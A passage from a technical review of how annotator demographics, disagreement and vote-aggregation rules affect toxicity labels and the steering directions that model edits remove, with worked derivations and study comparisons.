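Kumar and colleagues also asked their annotators about themselves and estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of rating a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other characteristics held constant. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) LGBTQ+ annotators had 1.64 times the odds of others, so if other annotators would rate 30% of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ annotators would rate about 41% toxic. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.33 times as high for parents as for non-parents.

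Experience mattered about as much as identity. People who had been targets of toxic comments had 1.48 times the odds of objecting to a comment as those who hadn't, while people who had only seen others attacked were less likely to object (odds ratio 0.78). Participants reported these experiences after rating the comments, so the task may have influenced their answers.

These odds measure only how often annotators objected, not to which comments. Religious and LGBTQ+ annotators both objected more often than average, quite possibly to different comments.

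POPQUORN allows a rough check on some of the results, though its age bands and race categories don't match exactly. The POPQUORN column gives the difference between ratings of the same comment, in points on the five-point scale.

| Comparison | Kumar and colleagues, odds ratio | POPQUORN, points |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.95 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Youngest adults and people in their late thirties | 1.24 | +0.14 |
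| People in their early sixties and people in their late thirties | 0.98 (not significant) | +0.45 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities and White people | 1.13 | Black +0.29, Hispanic −0.30 |
| Graduate degree and high school | 1.37 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Both studies found that women and men rate alike. Their findings differ on older people and on education, for which Pei and Jurgens found no significant effect. Kumar and colleagues may have found such a small difference by race because they put all minorities in one category. In POPQUORN, Black and Hispanic annotators differ from White annotators by about the same amount in opposite directions, so merging the two groups would hide both differences.

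POPQUORN's smaller effects need some caution. Pei and Jurgens' regression accounts for differences between comments but not between annotators, each of whom gave about 50 ratings. An annotator who is strict about one comment is usually strict about others, so 50 ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of 50 people. The regression treats the two as equivalent, which makes the averages, especially those of small groups, look more certain than they are.

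Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original scores for the same Reddit comments. White annotators' averages correlated with these scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the original annotators were probably White, but this doesn't follow from the correlations. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment with nine ratings has several from White people and about one from a Black person. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with the original scores regardless of who produced them.

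Goyal and colleagues found only tiny overall differences between annotator pools, even though they chose most of their comments for mentioning the annotators' own groups, where differences might be larger. Of the 25,500 comments, they chose 8,500 because they mentioned African Americans and another 8,500 because they mentioned LGBTQ people. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and statistically indistinguishable from those of the African American pool. The gap was wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. For insults, the control pool was slightly stricter than the African American pool.

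The pools disagreed more than odds so close to 1 suggest, because opposite disagreements cancel out. On about 12% of the comments, each specialized pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, with about as many differences in one direction as in the other. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched. The control pool found 7.2% of the comments with large gaps toxic, while the African American pool found 4.5% toxic. People outside a group can therefore judge comments that mention the group more harshly than its members do.

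Some of these gaps must be noise, since each pool supplied only five labels per comment. If scores for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two pools of five drawn from the same population will differ by at least a point more than 10% of the time. Noise alone wouldn't explain why the large gaps were more common on comments that mention identities, unless annotators within each pool also disagree more about such comments.

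Two pools of annotators can label the same share of comments toxic and still produce different edits. Suppose one pool excuses friendly uses of a reclaimed slur and objects to veiled insults, while the other does the reverse. Both might label 10% of comments toxic. But the two kinds of comment have different hidden states, so the average hidden state of the comments labeled toxic would differ between the pools, and so would the resulting edits. This follows from the formula for the difference of means. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on their pools' labels and did not build edits from them.

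Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined whether a score of 3 means the same thing when different groups give it. For each score from 0 to 4, they calculated the share of items with that score that were unsafe according to a reference judgment. If a group's scores track severity as the reference defines it, this share rises with every step. One metric measures how steadily it rises, and another measures how well a group's scores separate safe from unsafe items overall.

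When Mishra and colleagues used experts' judgments of AI-generated images as the reference, ratings from Latinx and East Asian subgroups rose least steadily, although these subgroups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. When the rest of the crowd replaced the experts as the reference, Black subgroups came last on both metrics. Which group seemed to use the scale badly therefore depended on whose judgment was the standard. In Kumar and colleagues' comment dataset, with the crowd as the reference, ratings rose least steadily among religious and LGBTQ+ annotators, who also objected more often.

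A low value on these metrics can mean that a group uses the scale erratically or that it sees severity differently, and the metrics don't distinguish the two. But they do show a problem with averaging scores or counting every score above some threshold as "toxic", because both methods treat a given score as meaning the same thing from everyone.

### Predicting one person's labels

If demographic groups label differently, knowing an annotator's age or gender might help a model predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 labels by 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. They then inserted a layer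 for each demographic group, such as women, that all its members shared. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

The demographic layers did not significantly improve predictions for any group. On women's labels, the basic model had a macro-F1 of 62.23, compared with 62.25 for the model with real gender groups and 62.41 for the model with random groups. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.

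This experiment favours the negative result, because the basic model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so gender could add little. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Beyond Demographics* by also testing on annotators whose labels were not in the training data. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from five datasets, including DICES-350 and both POPQUORN tasks. Different versions of the model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with the annotator's identification number, or all of these.

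For familiar annotators and new texts, the demographic details improved the predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the details hardly helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about women or Hispanic people.

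Xu and colleagues had more success with a model that sends each case to specialized subnetworks according to the annotator's demographics. On Kumar and colleagues' comments, it predicted individual ratings better than every other model tested, for every demographic group. But the model also receives the annotator's identity, and 40% of the annotators appeared in both the training and the test data (92% for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings). The result shows that this design works well, but it doesn't show that demographics reveal much about how an annotator the model hasn't seen would rate a comment.

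What does help is a sample of the person's earlier votes. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information about an annotator improve predictions:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

$H$ is the model's average prediction error, measured by logarithmic loss, on unseen labels $Y$. $X$ is the text, and $R$ is the information about the annotator given to the model. $R$ can be demographic details, examples of the annotator's past labels, or a value profile, which is a short description of the annotator's values that a language model writes from those examples.

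Annotators' past labels were the most informative, and value profiles kept more than 70% of that information on the four large datasets. Demographics usually added little information distinguishable from chance, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers well.

Sorensen and colleagues then grouped annotators by the value profile that best predicted their labels. On the larger part of DICES, which has 990 conversations, just two groups captured 60% of the usable information about annotators and predicted labels better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. DICES annotators therefore seem to fall into a few groups, but these groups don't coincide with race, age or gender. On Kumar and colleagues' data, the groups captured much less, so either people's views there are more varied or the method failed to find the groups.

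Kumar and colleagues left Perspective API's scores alone and changed only the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Choosing a threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and choosing one for each person improved it by 86%.

### How both findings can be true

Two groups can clearly differ in how often they call a comment toxic, even when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their vote. If 50% of group A and 40% of an equally large group B would call a certain comment toxic, that ten-point gap is much too large to be chance with 1,000 annotators from each group. Without knowing a person's group, the best guess is that they would vote "not toxic", which is right 55% of the time. That guess is right 60% of the time for members of B, and either guess is right 50% of the time for members of A, so knowing the group still gives an average of 55%. Two people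 from the same group agree 51% of the time, on average across the two groups, and two people from different groups agree 50% of the time.

Real data look much like this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied DICES, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and D3CODE, another collection of offensiveness labels. They write a person's label $y$ as a sum:

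$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

Here $c(x)$ is how people in general see text $x$, $\delta(x,z)$ is the shift shared by people with demographic profile $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part specific to the individual. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, while pairs overall agreed 63% to 71% of the time.

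If $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from person to person, averaging over $n$ people reduces its variance to $\sigma^2/n$ but does not change the shared shift. Group differences that are hard to detect in one person's vote can therefore be clear in an average. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they had language models predict labels. Giving the models an annotator's demographic profile raised their accuracy on individual votes only from 0.587 to 0.589. When the researchers also had the models reason about the profile and averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

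That second improvement may come partly from having predictions that vary between profiles at all. A model that sees only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so its average for a text will tend toward 0 or 1. Even meaningless variation between profiles could bring that average closer to a split vote.

The make-up of the annotator pool can affect an edit even though demographics barely predict individual labels. The direction used for an edit combines labels from thousands of comments and, in the Civil Comments collection, from thousands of people. Averaging mostly cancels personal quirks, but not tendencies that many annotators share. Such a tendency could follow demographic lines, or it could come from shared values or from attitudes such as the racial attitudes that affect labels on AAE.

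### Errors, unclear instructions and differing values

The 33 people who called the great-story comment toxic could have had different reasons. Someone skimming might have missed that the writer was quoting. Someone else might have noticed but not known whether Jigsaw's definition covers quoted swearing. Others might think that an obscenity spoils a discussion no matter who first said it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls these sources of disagreement operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. A majority vote treats all three as errors. Better training and checking can reduce actual errors, and clearer instructions can reduce ambiguity, but differing values require a decision about whose view should count.

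People also interpret the word "toxic" differently. Before their main study, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. About 60% of the answers mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned identity attacks or racism, and 19% mentioned profanity. Someone who thinks first of profanity will read the great-story comment differently from someone who thinks first of insults, even if the two share the same values.

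Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately why they decided as they did. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's reasons from the pattern of labels. They first use language models to list concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition", and to mark which ones occur in each text. They then fit a simple model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels. The model either adds up positive weights for the concepts present or applies a set of rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B both occur". Both versions treat a text as safe by default, and no concept can make it safer.

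The researchers tested the method on labels from five language models acting as annotators. The policy models matched these annotators' labels on 71% to 83% of the texts in one dataset and 74% to 80% in another. The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80%, but that holds for only some of the annotators. For one annotator, the rule-based version caught only 47% of the texts that the annotator had labeled unsafe. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o label texts under two instructions, one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the two sets of labels. The policy models can therefore reveal an annotator's consistent habits, but they get many individual labels wrong.

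Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a policy model to each human annotator in DICES-350 and compared each model's rules with those learned from the experts' labels. Some annotators had called conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. The task was to judge the reply, so the researchers count this as an operational failure. They used all 123 annotators, so some of these failures may come from the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

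Other differences pointed to gaps in the instructions. Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover either case. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values overlap here, since anyone who clarifies the instructions has to decide whether dodging a question is good enough.

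These three patterns don't explain most of the gap between the experts and the crowd, because they all involve annotators who called a conversation unsafe when the experts called it safe. In the original DICES comparison, the majority was stricter than the experts on only 4% of conversations and more lenient on 30%. Studying annotators' extra reasons for calling something unsafe can't explain why so many people saw no problem. They may have missed something, read the questions more narrowly, or cared less about the risks that worry experts. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

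The researchers also fitted policy models to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and then asks about Mount Everest. A majority of Millennials called this response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated annotators objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while those with less education did not. These are single examples, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the difference.

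Most groups had their own rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules accounted for a smaller share of disagreements with the majority among women, White people, Generation Z and people with college degrees. Oesterling and colleagues say this is because these groups are the largest in their categories, so the overall majority already reflects their views. Size can't fully explain the result for race, because the 123 annotators included 30 White people and 29 Black people.

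## How does the way votes are combined change the direction that is removed?

When annotators share a tendency, the rule for combining their votes determines how much that tendency affects the edit. Soft labels give a group of annotators influence over the direction roughly in proportion to its share of the votes, while majority-vote labels can give the same group much more influence than its share, or none.

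### Averaging votes and counting majorities

Let $z$ be a comment's training target. As in the derivation of LEACE, its covariance with the hidden state is the difference of means multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = \mathbb{E}[(h - \mu)\,z] = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This also holds for soft labels if each comment counts toward the toxic average $\mu_1$ with weight $z$ and toward the non-toxic average $\mu_0$ with weight $1-z$, and $p$ is the average label. The great-story comment then counts 0.44 toward one average and 0.56 toward the other.

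In the middle expression, the label is multiplied by $h - \mu$, which doesn't depend on the labels. The covariance is therefore linear in the labels. If $z$ is the average of the labels $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from $n$ annotators, then

$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \text{Cov}(h, z_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,d_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of comments that annotator $j$ calls toxic and $d_j$ is the difference of means computed from that annotator's labels alone. Soft labels thus give a weighted average of the vectors that the annotators would have produced separately. The weights aren't equal. An annotator who calls 20% of comments toxic has a weight of 0.16, more than three times that of an annotator who calls 5% toxic.

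The formula assumes that every annotator labels every comment, but in Civil Comments each annotator saw only a tiny part of the collection. In that case, the result holds on average if comments went to annotators at random, but annotators who labelled more comments have more weight.

The weights of a least-squares probe, $\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(h,z)$, are also linear in the labels. A logistic probe, the usual kind, has weights that are not linear in them, but its training depends on the labels only through this covariance and the overall share $p$. Training it on every vote separately therefore gives the same probe as training it on soft labels, as long as each comment carries the same total weight. The difference of means may matter more in practice, because Im and Li found that it steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model better than a classifier's direction in each of seven multiple-choice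 tests of behaviours such as refusal and wealth-seeking.

Majority vote is not linear in the votes, because a vote has an effect only when it changes which side wins. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that with independent annotators, one annotator's influence on the label equals the probability that the others are exactly tied. Suppose eight annotators each have an 80% chance of calling a comment toxic. They tie about 5% of the time, so a ninth vote rarely changes the label. If each has a 50% chance, they tie 27% of the time. Under soft labels, the ninth vote always moves the target by one ninth. Compared with soft labels, majority vote therefore gives less influence to people who dissent on lopsided comments and more to people who vote on close ones. A group with 30% of the votes on every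 comment never changes a label when the other 70% agree against it, however consistent the group is.

The paper also warns that majority vote can accumulate a bias that annotators share. It proves only an upper limit on this bias, but the actual size can be calculated for assumed voting rates. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a harmless comment toxic if it mentions some group, and a 40% chance otherwise. Soft labels preserve this 20-point gap on average. With nine independent votes, the majority calls 73% of the harmless comments that mention the group toxic, compared with 27% of the others, which widens the gap to 47 points. The effect reverses when both chances are low, so with chances of 20% and 10%, majority vote shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2.

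Some annotators consistently disagree with the majority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares individual annotators with the majority in eight labelling tasks. The majority matched most annotators about equally well when labelling joy, but when labelling sentiment it had very low agreement with more than 450 annotators, about a third of the pool.

A majority vote may discard valid opinions as well as careless mistakes. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from a collection of tweets labelled for sexism. The expert considered 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion, though this was only one expert's view. One tweet compares women to delicate flowers, which some people take as a compliment and others as sexism.

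In a second collection, annotators chose among eleven kinds of sexism. Five of these, including dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, made up 11% of the labels under majority vote and 26% when the researchers chose the label with the fewest votes. An edit like that of Cho and colleagues would have few examples of these five kinds to learn from.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose two invented groups label comments as toxic or not. Each comment is either hostile or not, and either in African American English (AAE) or not, and all four combinations are equally common. The hidden state has two perpendicular axes, one for hostility and one for AAE, and each takes the value 0 or 1. Group A calls a comment toxic if it is hostile or in AAE, while Group B calls it toxic only if it is hostile.

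The groups disagree only about comments in AAE that are not hostile. Call the label that these comments receive $s$. Both kinds of hostile comment have the label 1, and the remaining kind has the label 0. The average label is $(2+s)/4$, and the two parts of the covariance are

$$\text{hostility: } \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2+s}{4} = \frac{2-s}{8} \qquad \text{AAE: } \frac{1+s}{4} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2+s}{4} = \frac{s}{8}$$

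The direction is therefore proportional to $(2-s,\ s)$. If A casts 70% of the votes on every comment, majority vote sets $s = 1$ and gives $(1, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from pure hostility. Soft labels set $s = 0.7$ and give $(1.3, 0.7)$, which is 28 degrees from pure hostility. The soft-label vector is 70% of A's own vector $(1,1)$ plus 30% of B's $(2,0)$, consistent with the linear formula. If A casts 40% of the votes, majority vote sets $s = 0$ and gives pure hostility, while soft labels give $(1.6, 0.4)$, which is 14 degrees away from it.

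An engineer can also drop the disputed comments. The remaining toxic comments average $(1, 0.5)$ and the remaining non-toxic ones average $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means lies at 27 degrees regardless of A's share.

| Rule | A has 70% of the votes | A has 40% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45° | 0° |
| Soft labels | 28° | 14° |
| Disputed comments dropped, difference of means | 27° | 27° |
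| Disputed comments dropped, least-squares probe | 0° | 0° |

At 45 degrees, the edit pushes equally hard against AAE and hostility. At 28 degrees, it pushes a little over half as hard against AAE as against hostility, and at 14 degrees, a quarter as hard.

For a reader who agrees with B, soft labels are better than majority vote when A is large and worse when A is small, because averaging preserves part of every group's view. The rule in the last row gives B's direction in both cases, which suits this reader when the second feature is AAE. If the second feature were instead a coded insult that only its targets recognise, the arithmetic would be the same but A would be right, and the rule would miss the insult even when 70% of annotators object to it. No aggregation rule can be best in every case, because a rule uses only the votes, and the same votes can come from prejudice or from better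 knowledge.

These contrasts would be smaller in real data, because the angles of 45 and 0 degrees require every comment to receive votes in exactly the stated proportions. If five annotators are drawn at random for each comment from a pool that is 70% A, A has the majority on 84% of the disputed comments, and the direction lies at 36 degrees. If the pool is 40% A, the direction lies at 11 degrees. Small panels therefore make majority vote behave somewhat more like averaging.

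The direction also depends on how common each feature is. If a share $r$ of comments is hostile and an independent share $q$ is in AAE, A's labels push against AAE $q/r$ times as strongly as against hostility. If one comment in ten is hostile and one in a hundred is in AAE, A's own direction is only 6 degrees from the pure hostility direction. A consistent judgment about a rare kind of comment therefore changes the direction only slightly, whichever rule the engineer uses to combine votes.

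### Thresholds and dropped comments

A threshold other than one half changes which group wins. If A has 40% of the votes in the example and the engineer lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the direction jumps from 0 to 45 degrees. In a real collection, vote shares spread over the whole range, so the direction would turn more gradually as the threshold passed the shares of different comments.

The same threshold also affects comments differently depending on how many votes they have. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) points out that one objection among three annotators gives a score of 0.33, while 100 objections among 1,000 give 0.10.

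Under the Civil Comments rule, which counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, adding one vote to a small panel can change the label more often than many differences of opinion would. Take a comment that 40% of the whole annotator pool would call toxic. With three random votes, it has a 35% chance of a toxic label. With four, the chance rises to 52%, because two toxic votes are still enough, and with five it falls to 32%.

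FairCrowd, a method proposed by Singer and colleagues, splits comments into two sets by a sensitive feature and adjusts each set's threshold until both have nearly the same share of toxic labels. In the example with A at 70%, a strict version would raise the threshold for AAE comments above 0.7, and the direction would again capture only hostility. But equal shares are the wrong target if one set contains more hostility, and someone must first choose the feature used to split the comments.

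To recover views that the majority overrides, Oesterling and colleagues instead suggest adding the rules unique to underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority vote. Their rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, so this method recovers objections but not approval. In the example, it would add A's rule against AAE when A is a minority, but it would not recover B's view when B is a minority.

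In the example, dropping the disputed comments turned the difference of means toward AAE, so it is not a neutral choice. Without the harmless AAE comments, every remaining AAE comment is hostile, and AAE becomes a sign of toxicity in the data. A least-squares probe does not turn toward AAE, because hostility alone predicts the remaining labels perfectly. A logistic probe that starts with zero weights first moves at 27 degrees, and the angle approaches 0 as training continues, so the probe's final direction depends on when the engineer stops training.

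Xu and colleagues removed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic. With A at 40%, this rule drops the disputed comments and gives a direction at 27 degrees, further from B's view than either majority vote or soft labels. With A at 70%, it keeps the disputed comments as toxic and gives a direction at 45 degrees. The harmless AAE comments do not remain as examples of acceptable text in either case.

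### Random errors and consistent disagreement

Disagreement doesn't always turn the direction. Suppose each hard label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of what the comment says. The covariance becomes

$$\text{Cov}(h, z') = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\text{Cov}(h, z)$$

which is shorter but points the same way. Disagreement that depends on the content has no such property, as the example shows.

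Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how corrupted data affects difference-of-means steering. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. For each behaviour they had 1,000 pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. They corrupted up to 40% of 800 pairs, computed the direction from those 800, and used the other 200 to measure how far steering shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

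Steering generally still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Beyond that, the effect depended on the kind of corruption. Replacing pairs with random strings had little effect. Swapping the labels within pairs weakened steering considerably, but mainly by shortening the vector, and its angle hardly changed. This fits the formula, which predicts that swapping 30% of the pairs leaves the vector at 40% of its length. Anderson and colleagues note that this kind of error hardly affects a developer who can adjust the strength of steering.

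Coordinated corruption did more damage. When the researchers replaced some pairs with pairs for another behaviour, the vector turned toward that behaviour. If the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions, steering toward the intended one weakened and the model usually also took on some of the injected one, though the injected behaviour did not increase in a minority of the tests on the two larger models. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so such a test wouldn't reveal the problem. Using about ten times as much training data didn't solve it.

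Annotators' personal quirks should therefore mostly weaken an edit, while a tendency they share should change what it removes. This is an inference, because Anderson and colleagues didn't study toxicity or use labels from real groups of annotators. They also knew which data was corrupt, whereas nobody has a comparable set of known correct labels for disputed comments.

The tolerance of 10 to 20% also comes from balanced pairs, but only about one comment in ten is toxic in the Wikipedia contest file. If 10% of that file's labels flipped at random, half of the comments labelled toxic would be harmless, and the difference of means would shrink to about half its length.

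If annotators make random errors 20% of the time, the majority of five is wrong only 6% of the time, so majority vote gives a longer, cleaner vector than soft labels. But a developer can make up for lost length by increasing the strength of the edit, which would not correct a wrong angle. Majority vote has a clearer advantage when there are few texts, because chance differences between texts more easily change the direction of a short vector. Some recent edits use only 32 toxic sentences.

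Methods that clean the data can also remove dissent. Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, the Lee–Valiant estimator, which gives less weight to points far from the centre. It repaired most of the damage from random text and swapped labels when up to about 30% of the data was corrupted, and it often helped against coordinated corruption. But when the intended and injected behaviours were similar, it sometimes treated the intended data as outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. Applied to real comments, such an estimator would discount unusual ones whether they were errors or a minority's well-founded objections.

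In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead amplify the features that best separate the labelled classes before computing the direction. This raised the success of difference-of-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. But if annotators consistently label African American English (AAE) as toxic, AAE features also separate the classes, so the method could make the direction reflect that tendency more strongly.

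ProFS, the projection edit described earlier, seems at first unaffected by wrong labels. Uppaal, He and colleagues (*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, 2024) swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in a growing share of 500 text pairs, then used the pairs to edit GPT-2 medium. The unedited model scored 48.00% for toxicity.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
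|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61% | 26.83% |
| 10% | 42.08% | 26.50% |
| 30% | 45.84% | 26.81% |
| 50% | 51.40% | 28.15% |

At 50%, DPO left the model more toxic than before, while ProFS worked almost as well as with correct labels. For each pair, ProFS computes the difference $t_i$ between the two hidden states and removes the component along the average non-toxic text. It then finds the main directions of the differences, which depend only on

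$$\sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

Swapping a pair's labels turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, and the two minus signs cancel. (The average non-toxic text does change slightly, which may explain the small rise at 50%.) Swapping every label would also leave the edit working as before.

ProFS is robust to these swaps because it hardly uses information about which text in a pair is toxic. The judgment lies in the choice of pairs, and Uppaal and colleagues reused the pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated with their probe. The test therefore shows little about disputed offensiveness, where people may disagree about whether either text is toxic.

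ProFS could handle some disagreements worse than the difference of means does. If one group considers the AAE version of a sentence more offensive than the standard version, and an equally large group thinks the reverse, their judgments cancel in the difference of means. In ProFS, both groups' pairs add the same term to the sum, so they make it more likely that the edit removes the difference between AAE and standard English.

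### Models of annotator reliability

Many engineers don't count all votes equally. The Dawid–Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. A common procedure starts from the majority labels, measures how often each annotator matches them, gives the better-matching annotators more weight, computes new labels and repeats. In a simplified version with one accuracy $a_j$ per annotator, the label depends on

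$$\log\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{not toxic})} = b + \sum_j v_j \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is $+1$ for a "toxic" vote and $-1$ for the opposite, and $b$ reflects how common toxic comments are overall. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% counts more than five times as much as one with 60%.

Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy works well if a true label exists and annotators make errors independently. In the worked example, it increases the larger group's advantage. Each comment gets five votes from annotators drawn at random from a pool that is 70% group A. Majority vote labels 84% of the harmless AAE comments toxic. Measured against those labels, A's members are 98% accurate and B's are 84% accurate, although both groups apply their own standards perfectly. After one round of reweighting, two members of A outvote three members of B. After the second, one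 member of A outvotes four members of B, and more than 99% of the disputed comments are labeled toxic. The removed direction moves from 36 degrees to almost 45.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a similar problem with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models recovered the minority's labels less often. Any method that gives each item a single yes-or-no label has this limit, because the label can match only one group when the groups disagree.

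MACE, a widely used successor of Dawid–Skene, assumes that an annotator either gives the one true answer or ignores the item. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, which estimates a separate true label for each group. A project that relied on MACE could therefore mistake careful annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

The simulation favours NUTMEG because members of each group share one opinion, which matches the model's assumption. On POPQUORN's real labels, NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. That fits the earlier finding that demographic groups explain little of the variation in individual labels. NUTMEG also needs enough votes from the minority. In the simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's views when the minority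 made up 30% of the pool, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%.

Other projects use reliability scores to remove annotators altogether. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on DICES-350 and on a survey of crowdworkers. Both datasets still include the people whom earlier checks had identified as spammers. They ranked annotators by MACE, by average agreement with others and by CrowdTruth, a method that makes some allowance for ambiguous items. On DICES-350, MACE and average agreement were slightly better at identifying spammers than the baseline of removing nobody, but only when they removed a few percent of annotators. On the survey, no method beat that baseline.

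Removing more than about 5% eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators under every method. One reason is that spammers often don't look unusual. The spammers the methods could identify tended to give the same answer every time, and someone who always chooses the most common answer can agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and criticises the habit of treating annotators as "noisy sensors" of a single truth. It also calls majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination. The criticism of the "noisy sensors" view fits the evidence on disputed comments well, but the claim about majority vote is too general for toxicity labels. The measured demographic differences in those labels are mostly small, and majority vote can shrink a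 gap between groups as well as widen it.

The concern about removing people to raise agreement applies even to datasets that researchers use to study disagreement. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Pei and Jurgens used a MACE threshold to exclude annotators when they built POPQUORN. If some of those annotators sincerely disagreed with the others, the published labels understate how much people disagree.

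## Does training on soft labels preserve minority judgments?

A soft label keeps the outvoted annotators' share of the votes in the training target, whereas majority vote discards it. Classifiers trained on soft labels usually come somewhat closer to the real split of votes, but on disputed texts they make nearly the same decisions as classifiers trained on majority votes. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) therefore claims more than the evidence supports when it says that soft labels ensure minority perspectives "are included rather than being overlooked". "Minority" here means the annotators outvoted on a text, who may or may not belong to a social minority.

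### The soft-label loss

Let $s_i$ be the share of annotators who called comment $i$ toxic, and $q_i$ the probability that a classifier gives. Training on soft labels minimizes the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, s_i \log q_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-q_i) \,\big]$$

For a single comment, this loss is lowest when $q_i = s_i$, so the ideal output for the great-story comment is 0.44. A hard label replaces $s_i$ with 0 or 1, which removes one of the two terms.

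A logistic probe computes $q_i = \sigma(z_i)$ from a score $z_i$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is $q_i - s_i$. Suppose that training instead uses a single vote $y_i$, drawn at random from the comment's votes each time the comment comes up. The derivative is then $q_i - y_i$, and because $y_i$ equals $s_i$ on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,q_i - y_i\,] = q_i - s_i$$

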